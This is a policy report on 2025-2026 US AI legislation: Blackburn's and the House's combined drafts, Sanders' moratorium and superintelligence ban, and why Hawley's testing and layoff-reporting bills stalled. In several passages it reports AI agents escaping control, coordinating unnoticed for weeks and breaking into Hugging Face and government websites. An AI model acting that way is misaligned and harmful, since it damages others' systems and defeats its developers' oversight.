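In the March summary, the Labor Department would collect the layoff figures and the Energy Department would test the models, with no provision for either to use the other's results. Blackburn's draft would therefore have had about the same effect as passing Hawley's two bills separately. An integrated bill might have had labor economists use the test results to predict which occupations a new model would affect, and later check those predictions against employers' reports.

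Senator Blackburn did not emphasize the combination either. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from her office, lists both programs under "Protecting Communities", along with a measure on data centers and electricity prices. Her op-ed, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Aims to Establish National Safety Standards* (Blackburn, 2026), mentions neither program and argues for the bill mostly on behalf of children, musicians, conservatives and people who live near data centers.

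### How much state law would the draft override?

Commentators disagreed about preemption. CFO Dive reported that the bill would override conflicting state AI requirements but allow stricter protections for minors. In *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*, Lennett (2026) thought that Blackburn had added protections for children, creators and conservatives to overcome resistance to preemption. Lennett thought the Energy Department program was also meant to reassure lawmakers worried about losing state safety laws.

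Latham & Watkins read the draft more narrowly. The draft's last title preserves "generally applicable" laws, such as ordinary consumer protection rules that also cover AI. Some other titles would override state law on their subjects. For example, the children's title would displace conflicting state rules but let states go further.

The narrower reading seems better because the March summary contains no general ban on state AI laws and no longer mentions the December provision on catastrophic risk. Even under that reading, courts would have to decide some conflicts between federal and state rules. But Blackburn's promise of "one federal rulebook" and the full title's reference to eliminating "Regulatory Interstate Chaos" suggest broader preemption than the summary describes.

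### Who supported it?

Two prominent allies of Trump endorsed the December outline. Steve Bannon, the president's former strategist and host of *War Room*, said it would stop "tech bros" from getting rich by exploiting Americans. Mike Davis, who runs the Article III Project, a conservative legal group, called it "a major MAGA victory" and said it put American workers first. Blackburn organized the bill around protecting the "4 Cs" (children, creators, conservatives and communities), a slogan Davis had coined.

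By April 22, 2026, Senator Blackburn had a longer list of backers. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026), from her office, names 23 supporters. Ten represent creators or copyright owners, including the Recording Industry Association of America, the Motion Picture Association and the Authors Guild. Others, such as ParentsSOS and Enough Is Enough, work to protect children online.

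Four AI policy groups also signed on: Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI, Encode AI and the AI Policy Network. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network praised the Energy Department tests as preparation for superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI came closest to endorsing the combination of worker protection and AI oversight, calling the provisions on "model evaluation, accountability, and workforce impact" a strong starting point for bipartisan talks.

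The list includes no labor union and no sitting Democrat. The closest to a sitting Democrat is Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Yet Blackburn borrowed heavily from Democrats' work. Besides the bills that Blumenthal, Warner and Durbin had written with Hawley, her draft contained proposals from Chris Coons of Delaware on digital replicas, Peter Welch of Vermont on copyright subpoenas and Maria Cantwell of Washington on labeling AI-generated content.

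Democrats had obvious reasons not to support the draft, which carried the president's name, would require audits of AI systems for bias against conservatives, and would write his order against "woke AI" into law. A Democrat who wanted Warner's layoff reports would have had to accept all of that too. Unions had less to gain than the labor title suggests, since it would count layoffs without giving workers any power to prevent them.

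### Who opposed it?

The Foundation for American Innovation made the most detailed attack. It objected to handing model weights to the Energy Department and argued that the copyright title would make nearly every major AI model illegal. Under current law, a copyright owner generally has to show that a new work is substantially similar to the original. The draft would instead treat any AI output that "derives from" copyrighted work as an infringement, and in some sense everything a language model writes derives from its training data. The objection is strong because AI companies would have to fight the whole bill to defeat that title, even if they could accept the rest.

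The think tank's criticism of the liability title is weaker. It noted that product liability has traditionally been a matter for state law, and cited the Supreme Court's 1938 ruling that there is no general federal common law. That ruling limits what federal judges can invent but does not stop Congress from creating a right to sue. The think tank did support requiring foreign AI developers to name an American agent who can receive lawsuits. It did not specifically criticize the layoff reports, so the labor program was apparently not why it found the bill unacceptable.

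The White House also had a different plan, which it released two days after Blackburn published her draft. The administration asked Congress to avoid creating new regulatory bodies, leave the copyright question to the courts and stop states from regulating AI development. On jobs, it recommended more federal studies and training, according to Latham & Watkins, while Blackburn wanted to require reports. Asked about her draft, a White House spokesperson mentioned only "productive conversations" with lawmakers.

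Critics of preemption mostly targeted this wider national effort. In March, more than 50 Republican state lawmakers told Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about federal interference with state AI laws, Lennett reported. Blackburn had been on their side in 2025, when she helped defeat a ban on state AI regulation 99 to 1 in the Senate. Her later promise of a single national rulebook was a smaller change than it looks, since she had always said that Congress should pass its own protections before limiting the states.

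The draft apparently never became a bill. Latham & Watkins noted on March 26 that Blackburn had not introduced it, and her office was still calling it a discussion draft on April 22. Roll Call expected several committees to claim jurisdiction if she introduced it, and said most of the bills she had borrowed from had not received markups.

### A bipartisan House draft

On June 4, 2026, three House Republicans and three House Democrats published another combined proposal, the 269-page Great American AI Act, which was also only a discussion draft. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the group.

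The draft's safety rules were closer to a financial audit than to the Energy Department's tests. They would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Each company would publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks, including risks from models it used only internally, and licensed outside auditors would check its compliance twice a year. Companies would have to report safety incidents within 15 days and imminent dangers within 24 hours, and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. The rules on internal use and incident reports would have filled two gaps in the Risk Evaluation Act.

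The labor provisions were milder. The Labor Department would set up a hub to study AI's effects on workers, and layoff notices would include more information about AI. The draft also included grants for AI education. Like Blackburn's draft, it borrowed from existing bills, including the Future of AI Innovation Act, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) noted.

In exchange, states would lose, for three years, the power to enforce laws specifically regulating AI development. Trahan's office said the safety standards in California, New York and Illinois belonged at the federal level and that state attorneys general could still enforce them there. Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", and his group ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. Steinhauser liked the draft's attention to loss of control but also objected to overriding the states.

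The two men's groups had both supported Blackburn's draft less than two months earlier. The drafts differ in many ways, but that support suggests the groups were willing to accept a bill that combined safety, labor and many other issues, as long as it did not take too much power from the states. Business objected for other reasons. NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked the education and workforce provisions but criticized the audits and the requirement that developers share data.

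The House draft had Democratic sponsors, unlike Blackburn's, but it did not win over organized labor. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, and Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, gave it a "hard no", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). They called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense and said it would block responsible state laws. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, also opposed preempting state laws, which he called a "non-starter".

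## What did Bernie Sanders propose, and did he join the others?

As of May 2026, Bernie Sanders had not cosponsored Hawley's Risk Evaluation Act or Job Impacts Act. He wanted stronger measures. In October 2025 his committee staff proposed a shorter working week, a tax on automation and large ownership stakes for workers. In 2026 he introduced bills to stop construction of AI data centers and to ban superintelligence.

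### The estimate of 97 million lost jobs

*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, a report published by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff on October 6, 2025, estimated that AI and automation could replace 97 million American jobs, roughly three in five, within ten years. The estimate included 89 percent of fast food and counter workers, 64 percent of accountants and 47 percent of truck drivers.

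Axios' *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds* (2025) described this as a "ChatGPT-based analysis". That is accurate, although the staff did not simply ask a chatbot how many jobs would disappear. They worked in four steps:

1. They took descriptions of 15,638 tasks in 774 occupations from O*NET, a database that the Labor Department sponsors.
2. They asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, whether machines could do each task within ten years: not at all, with a person involved, partly or fully.
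3. They combined the ratings into a score for each occupation, counting core tasks twice as heavily as supplemental ones, and converted the score into a percentage of jobs lost.
4. They multiplied that percentage by the number of people in the occupation in 2023 and added up the results.

The staff relied on GPT-4.1 for every judgment about what machines could do and did the arithmetic themselves. They did not describe checking its ratings against those of human experts.

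The third step is the weakest. Suppose that a clerk's job has two core tasks and one supplemental task. The model rates one core task as fully automatable (1), the other as partly automatable (say 0.5) and the supplemental task as not automatable (0). The score would be:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 0.6

If the score were the percentage of jobs lost, 60,000 of 100,000 clerks would lose their jobs. But employers might keep all the clerks and have them serve more customers, or reorganize the work and cut 80,000. The weights also ignore time, so a core task that takes five minutes a week counts as much as one that takes up every morning.

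Economists usually distinguish the tasks AI can affect from the jobs it will eliminate. The staff said they were building on research by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which found that future language models could affect more than half of the tasks in 46 percent of jobs. Estimating job losses from that finding would require assumptions about prices and demand. The staff's method included no such assumptions, and it also left out new occupations.

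Even Dario Amodei's forecast, which the staff quoted, was much lower. Unemployment of 20 percent would mean about 34 million people out of work. Some people who lost jobs would find others, so the two figures measure different things, but the gap is still very large.

The staff acknowledged that nobody knew what would happen. They called the estimate "one potential future", in which corporations pushed ahead aggressively, and said it had all of ChatGPT's limitations. In effect, the estimate is GPT-4.1's prediction of what machines could do by 2035, multiplied by the number of people who do that work now.

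The staff's evidence from company documents is better, though it shows what companies want more than how many jobs will be lost. Aurora, which makes self-driving trucks, listed "no workers compensation" among its product's advantages in a presentation to investors. JPMorgan Chase expected its operations workforce to shrink by about 10 percent over five years, a much smaller cut than the estimate would suggest. The staff also misleadingly shortened a quotation from UnitedHealth. Their summary says the company expects that "AI will direct over half of our calls", next to a figure for employee buyouts. The full sentence ends with "to the best resource", so the company was talking about routing calls.

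### Shorter hours, worker ownership and a robot tax

Most of the staff's remedies would give workers more of the money and power that come from higher productivity, whatever causes that productivity. Sanders had campaigned on several of them long before ChatGPT was released.

The standard working week would fall from 40 hours to 32 with no loss of pay. A worker who earns $800 for 40 hours would earn $800 for 32, so her hourly pay would rise from $20 to $25. If AI made her 25 percent more productive, her employer would get the same output for the same money, and she would get an extra day off each week. If it didn't, the same output would require more paid hours, which could encourage her employer to automate her job.

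Large companies would have to transfer at least 20 percent of their stock to workers over ten years through "Democratic Employee Ownership Funds". Workers would profit when software raised the company's value. Workers laid off because of AI would receive severance in stock. Workers would also elect at least 45 percent of the board, enough to influence decisions about AI but not to outvote the shareholders' directors.

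The stock plan would help some workers much more than others. A 20 percent stake in a $100 billion software company with 5,000 employees comes to $4 million per worker, while the same stake in an equally valuable retailer with 500,000 employees comes to $40,000. Retail and fast food workers, who face some of the largest job losses in the staff's estimate, would tend to get the least. The staff also wanted at least $10 billion in loan money to help workers buy whole businesses.

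The robot tax would be an excise tax on AI and automation technology, with the revenue going to displaced workers. The staff gave no rate and did not define "robot". They also proposed ending tax breaks that let companies write off equipment quickly, which they estimated would raise around $1.5 trillion over ten years. This second proposal has better support from economists, because Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that the US tax code favors automation over labor. It could also avoid the need to define a robot if it covered all equipment.

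Other proposals would strengthen unions so they could bargain over AI. Employers would have to stay neutral during organizing drives and recognize a union once most workers had signed cards. The staff cited dockworkers' contracts that limit automation and a 2023 agreement on AI between Microsoft's ZeniMax studio and the Communications Workers of America. The staff also wanted Congress to pass the PRO Act, which Hawley opposed, and repeal the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which lets states adopt right-to-work laws.

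The list also included a requirement that companies report layoffs caused by automation. The staff proposed adding it to the federal WARN Act and extending that law to smaller layoffs. Hawley and Warner introduced their own reporting bill a month later.

On June 18, 2026, Sanders proposed sharing the gains from AI with everyone, including people who had never worked for a large company. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* describes a bill that would give the public half ownership of the largest AI companies through a fund financed by a one-time tax on their stock.

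### The data center moratorium

By then Sanders was also warning about human survival. His Guardian op-ed, *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, recalled his committee work on AI and described a "very real fear" that a superintelligent system could replace humans in controlling the planet. On December 16, 2025, he endorsed a national halt to data center construction and was probably the first member of Congress to do so, according to *Bernie Sanders endorses data center moratorium* (Davidson, 2025). His reasons for the halt at that point were jobs and children's development.

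Sanders introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214) on March 25, 2026, with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York. No single event prompted the bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) noted that more than 100 communities had already enacted their own moratoriums, and quoted AI executives, including Amodei, who had said they would support slowing down if others did too.

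The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers anywhere in the country. The definition covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale". It also covers any site that draws more than 20 megawatts and has either very high-powered server racks or liquid cooling, so it could include a large physics supercomputer that ran no AI. Existing data centers could keep operating, so companies could continue training new models in them.

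The halt would last until Congress passed one or more laws that expressly ended it and did all of the following:

- required the government to approve AI products before release;
- prevented AI from displacing workers and shared the companies' wealth with the public;
- protected electricity customers and the environment, let communities reject new data centers, denied those projects subsidies and guaranteed union jobs at them.

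This bill links labor and safety more tightly than the two discussion drafts did, because its conditions require action on both. But it would not itself create a testing program or protect any worker's job. It is meant to give companies that want to build again a reason to lobby for regulation. The conditions would put pressure on lawmakers but not bind them, since a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions.

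Warner called a moratorium "idiocy" at an Axios event in late March and argued that China would move faster. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez had tried to address that concern by proposing to ban exports of chips and other computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. Since few countries, if any, have laws on all these subjects, the ban would end most American sales of AI chips abroad, but China could still use chips it made itself.

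In August the bill was still in the Commerce Committee, and Sanders was its only Senate sponsor, according to LegiScan's *US SB4214*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Recent incidents prompted the superintelligence bill, unlike the moratorium. When Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, 2026, they cited incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in which AI systems had escaped control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, says that more than 1,000 agents had coordinated in the OpenAI incident and that the company took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors also accused the three companies of ignoring their earlier promises to stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards.

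Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The same day, OpenAI released its Astra model. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

The ban on developing or deploying superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause on other advanced AI would last until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had established safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Companies would then need the department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could also order companies to disconnect, modify or disable dangerous systems. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company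 could lose its authorization to operate.

Sanders and Casar published two versions of how an AI system must compare with humans to count as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, covers any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 announcement, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required a system to exceed humans across "most domains". The difference matters because the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Under the summary's wording, a prosecutor might argue that some models already on the market qualified. Tom's Guide concluded that the bill would not automatically ban existing chatbots.

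Casar said the bill would also immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, including AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. The halt could affect much of the leading companies' current research, depending on how much human involvement the department required.

The summary contains no measures for workers. In March, Sanders made protection from job loss a condition for resuming construction, but by September he was treating loss of control as an emergency that needed its own bill.

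Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely result of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity", according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The sponsors' announcement named no Republican supporters in Congress. The bill was still in committee in November, and Sanders plans to revive it in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

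### Did Sanders sign Hawley's bills?

Sanders was not listed as a sponsor of either bill as of May 2026, according to the legislative tracker PolicyRisk. The official texts from the U.S. Congress name only Hawley and Blumenthal as original sponsors of the Risk Evaluation Act, and only Hawley and Warner as original sponsors of the Job Impacts Act. By May, PolicyRisk showed that Marsha Blackburn had joined both bills and Tim Kaine had joined the second. In June, the Risk Evaluation Act's cosponsors still came only from Connecticut and Tennessee, according to a listing of U.S. Congress bills.

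These lists predate the July disclosures about escaped agents, so Sanders could have signed one of the bills later. But by then he had gone at least six months without signing either, and in September he was promoting a much stricter bill.

Sanders could have signed the bills without giving up his own proposals. His support would have mattered most on the Job Impacts Act, because he leads the Democratic side of the HELP Committee and will probably chair it from January. He probably didn't sign more because he had different priorities than because he opposed the bills, since his staff had also asked for layoff reports and his moratorium bill would require federal review of AI products.

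### Four senators, five remedies

| Remedy | Hawley | Blumenthal | Warner | Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measure job losses | Quarterly counts from employers | Study of labor market risks within the testing program | Quarterly counts; later, voluntary data on AI use | Layoff notices that identify automation |
| Test frontier AI | Compulsory testing before release | Same bill as Hawley | None in his jobs bills | Government approval before release |
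| Retrain workers | Counts retraining but does not fund it | None in the testing bill | Tax incentives for employers | Doubts that retraining can keep up |
| Redistribute the gains | Rejects a universal basic income | None in the testing bill | A commission to study taxes and benefits | Worker stock, a robot tax and a public fund |
| Halt development or construction | No general halt, but would stop self-driving trucks from replacing drivers | None in the testing bill | Opposes a moratorium | A data center moratorium, a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence |

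The senators often relied on the same evidence. Sanders's staff and Hawley both used the forecast of 10 to 20 percent unemployment, and Blumenthal and Sanders both cited the OpenAI incident. In February 2026, Hawley put the loss of paid jobs "at the top of the list" of AI's risks, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

The senators disagreed about how much the government needed to know before acting. Warner wanted data first, and Hawley and Blumenthal wanted test results before choosing permanent rules. Sanders thought the companies' own warnings were reason enough to stop them now. His staff also doubted that retraining could solve the problem, because a factory worker who learned to code might find that AI had taken that job too.

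Hawley and Sanders also differed over who should own the technology. Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies and is willing to discuss a guaranteed minimum income, while Hawley would mostly rely on disclosure, testing and lawsuits. But both see work as more than a source of income, and Sanders has called it part of "human fulfillment".

Sanders still agreed with Hawley and Warner that employers should report AI layoffs, and with Hawley and Blumenthal that the government should examine powerful models before release. A narrow bill on those two points could have won support from all four senators, though Sanders would have considered it inadequate.

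### Does calling for a halt help?

The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders’s New, Necessary, Bold Act* argues that Sanders cared more about starting a conversation than passing the moratorium. He hoped to reach people in the technology industry and Republican voters who reject most of his other politics. He cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 55 percent of Americans, including a majority of Republicans, thought AI would do more harm than good in their lives. A call to stop building is easier to understand than a bill about computing thresholds, and it can make mandatory testing look moderate.

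Opposition to data centers brings together people who disagree about almost everything else. Understanding AI reported that hundreds of people attended a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan, in September 2025 to oppose a billion-dollar project, when the commission usually drew about three. That was before Sanders endorsed a national halt, and The New Republic acknowledges that he tapped into existing opposition. Governors JB Pritzker of Illinois and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania later became less enthusiastic about data centers, but they had local voters to worry about regardless of what Sanders did.

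The sponsor lists give some support to the argument that proposing a halt loses Republican support. After five months, the moratorium had no Republican sponsor in the Senate, while each of Hawley's bills had two, including Hawley. Most congressional Republicans still supported the industry, and Trump opposed stronger oversight. Warner's reaction suggests that a halt could lose Democratic votes as well.

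However, the moratorium contained demands on climate, subsidies and union labor that would have put off many Republicans, so its failure to attract them is weak evidence of how they would view a halt alone. The superintelligence ban is a better test of Republican support because it omitted those demands, and Sanders appeared with Steve Bannon at a September conference on AI. But the ban would create a cabinet department that could license an entire industry, which senators who distrust federal regulation would find hard to support even if they fear superintelligence.

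## How far did the two bills get in Congress, and what held them back?

By early December 2026, neither bill had got past the committee that first received it. The official congressional texts show that the Senate referred each bill to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

| Stage | Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Job Impacts Act (S. 3108) |
|---|---|---|
| Referral | Commerce Committee, September 29, 2025 | HELP Committee, November 5, 2025 |
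| Hearing on the bill | None | None |
| Committee vote | None | None |
| Vote of the full Senate | None | None |

In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no action on the Risk Evaluation Act after its referral. On September 1, a tracker's copy of the U.S. Congress record showed no action on the Job Impacts Act after its referral either. Reporting on AI legislation from then until December 4 mentions no hearing or vote on either bill. The Senate held hearings on AI and the workforce in July and on rogue AI in September, but neither was on these bills.

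### What changed in September 2026

OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but Congress reacted most strongly in September. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their global competitors than about safety, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. He also said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

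Two days later, Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI. He sent its chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and asked for answers by October 1, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). That weekend, Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and xAI's Elon Musk called for more government oversight. AI-related stocks fell around the world on Monday, Reuters reported.

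On September 15, Solender reported that Hawley and Blumenthal had written to congressional leaders asking for a vote on the Risk Evaluation Act. They argued that the recent attacks had "removed lingering doubts concerning the ability of these agents to wreak havoc" on computer infrastructure. They concluded that Congress could not wait much longer and should not rely on companies to evaluate their own models.

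The incidents were good evidence for both conclusions. Ten House members from both parties made a similar argument in their own letter, noting that OpenAI was unaware for about a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. But the incidents were weaker evidence for this bill, because its ban would not have covered OpenAI's internal tests.

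Hawley also made a more modest case for the bill, saying that the administration was already doing some testing informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Earlier that year, he had called the bill "pretty modest" in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026).

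More incidents came to light after the letter. By the end of September, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three US federal agencies and tried to access an Australian government site, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*. The Senate still left for the election campaign without voting on the bill.

### The committee chairs

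Shortly before becoming chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee in January 2025, Ted Cruz said on his podcast, "I can decide what bills get marked up and what bills don't," according to Broadband Breakfast's *Thune Hands Cruz Chairman’s Gavel at Senate Commerce Committee* (2025). He favored a "light-touch" approach to AI and called it "a terrible idea" to make innovators go to the federal government first.

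Cruz was criticizing Democratic proposals, months before the Risk Evaluation Act existed. The bill would make developers join a federal program before releasing a model, which is close to what he opposed, although it wouldn't let the government reject a model.

By September 2026, Cruz was willing to consider some regulation and was negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks with Majority Leader John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. This was bad for Hawley and Blumenthal, because Cruz, as committee chairman, could schedule a markup and Thune could schedule a floor vote, and both were working on a different bill.

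Marsha Blackburn became a cosponsor in March 2026. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggested that, as a subcommittee chair, she might have enough influence to get the bill considered. In June she was still the only cosponsor among the committee's 28 members.

Hawley and Blumenthal had more success with their GUARD Act, which the Judiciary Committee approved unanimously. Both senators sit on that committee, which probably helped, but protecting children from chatbots is also an easier subject than testing frontier AI.

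The Job Impacts Act's stall in the HELP Committee is harder to explain, since Hawley is a member and Sanders, who also wanted layoff reports, leads its Democrats. The committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, decides what it takes up, but there is little public evidence of his reasons. Other members had their own plan for measuring AI's effects on work, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which got more attention at the July hearing.

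By late September, Warner was also treating safety as more urgent than jobs. He told the Senate that if Congress didn't get safety right, it might "miss" the other problems, including the workforce, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

### Competing bills

The proposal from Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar would have legally required AI companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, known as a "duty of care". The commerce secretary could have demanded proof that they were doing so. If the government tried to block a model, the company could have challenged the decision in federal court. Reuters could not determine which steps would count as reasonable.

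On September 29, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said that without a bipartisan agreement, any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress.

One of the main disputes was over a provision in the draft that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. She had given feedback but was not part of the talks in mid-September. Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for federal rules that would let states set stricter ones.

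The Risk Evaluation Act avoids this dispute by leaving state laws alone. That makes the bill easier for Democrats to support, but the sponsors therefore cannot offer Cruz or the AI companies preemption in exchange for accepting compulsory tests.

Warner had his own testing bills. In July he introduced the Secure AI Development Act, which would require government testing of the most advanced models, according to *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (Curi, 2026). On September 29 he asked the Senate to pass what he called a pared-down measure by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) identifies the measure as the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026.

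The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. The Risk Evaluation Act does not set a testing schedule or require incident reports.

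Cruz blocked Warner's request, saying the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and federal rules to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. The Risk Evaluation Act would give another department broad authority with no role for judges, so he would probably object to it for similar reasons.

Republicans could not pass a bill of their own this way either. On September 16, John Kennedy of Louisiana sought unanimous consent for his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require advanced AI models to have a developer-controlled "kill switch". Rand Paul of Kentucky objected because he worried that the mandate might reach search engines and medical software, and he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks first, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*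 (2026).

In the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan were promoting the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Like the Great American AI Act, which they had published as a discussion draft, it would make large developers publish safety plans and would override state laws on AI development for three years. Trahan argued that the Commerce Department should oversee AI safety in public, rather than leave it "buried inside the national security apparatus". Her criticism could also apply to the Risk Evaluation Act, which would rely partly on classified tests.

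Hawley himself was promoting another bill by the end of September. In a Washington Post op-ed, he supported mandatory pre-release testing for national security reasons, but also announced legislation to make companies liable for harm by AI agents they had designed recklessly. At the rogue AI hearing the next day, he focused on liability. MeriTalk reported that his plan would also make users liable if they deployed agents recklessly.

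With so many proposals, a member of Congress could support AI safety without supporting the Risk Evaluation Act. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, thought multiple House bills already had enough support to pass and called the delay "very much a leadership issue", according to the Associated Press' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). Roll Call wrote that no bill had a critical mass of support. The leaders didn't hold votes, so neither view was tested.

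### The calendar

Speaker Mike Johnson canceled the House votes planned for September 17, so the House began its recess a day early and would not return until after the November 3 election. The Senate stayed about two weeks longer. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said he did not see an AI proposal far enough along to get a vote, and pointed to the tight schedule and other priorities. Kennedy said passing an AI bill before the election "would be impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*).

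In June, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that a large group of Democrats preferred to act after the election, when they might have more control over the result.

The calendar only partly explains why the bills stalled. The Risk Evaluation Act had been in committee for almost a year when its sponsors wrote their letter, and the Senate found time for other votes. Just before leaving, it considered the Ratepayer Protection Act, which was meant to stop data centers from raising other customers' electricity bills. The House had passed that bill 417 to 3, but in the Senate it got 57 of the 60 votes it needed, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*.

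Most Senate Democrats wanted mandatory standards, so they opposed the data center bill, which would only require state regulators to consider new ones. Many Republicans were wary of mandatory rules for AI. More floor time alone would not have resolved this disagreement.

### Opposition from Johnson and Trump

Johnson said warnings about AI wiping out humanity were overstated and companies could "self-police". He also warned that a moratorium on AI development would make the United States lose its lead over China. The Risk Evaluation Act contains no moratorium, so this is not a good argument against it, but as Speaker, Johnson has great influence over what the House votes on. On September 29, he said Congress would "continue to assess" and did not commit to any legislation.

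President Trump went further on September 14, calling fears about AI a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Reuters took similar remarks that day as an indication that he would not sign new AI rules.

His opposition probably mattered even though he had no bill to veto. Senators facing difficult elections had little reason to take a risky vote on a bill that the House would ignore and the president would probably reject. But some Republicans differed with him. Thune said that Congress could put guardrails around the most serious threats without falling behind in the AI race. Thom Tillis of North Carolina disputed the word "hoax", although he wanted industry to design the first rules.

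### Lobbying and campaign money

There is little evidence that the AI industry stopped the two bills. Chemical Facility Security News expected companies to oppose the Risk Evaluation Act, but the industry's best-documented lobbying was for a federal law to replace the growing number of state rules.

In June, Altman met Johnson, Sanders and the Democratic leaders of both chambers to promote OpenAI's recommendations, which included mandatory review of models. OpenAI wanted this review to come with national rules, and Semafor reported that it wanted Congress to build on existing state measures, including a relatively strong Illinois law that Anthropic also supported. A deal was harder to reach because Hawley and other Republican critics of the technology companies were reluctant to give the companies anything that looked like a victory.

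Industry leaders may have had more influence through the White House. The New Indian Express reported that Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and former White House AI adviser David Sacks were advising Trump, who favored rapid development with few restrictions. They may not have caused his opposition, since he had other reasons, including competition with China and the stock market.

The effect of campaign money is even harder to judge. Researchers often compare donations with votes, but no senator has voted on either bill. Donations could still have influenced which bills leaders chose to ignore, but that kind of influence would leave much less public evidence.

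### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The administration's voluntary measures gave opponents of legislation an alternative. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners". The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop classified tests, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

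The order partly overlaps with the Risk Evaluation Act, but companies can decline to take part and Trump could withdraw the order at any time. In early August, the administration had finished a framework for the tests but had not disclosed its contents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

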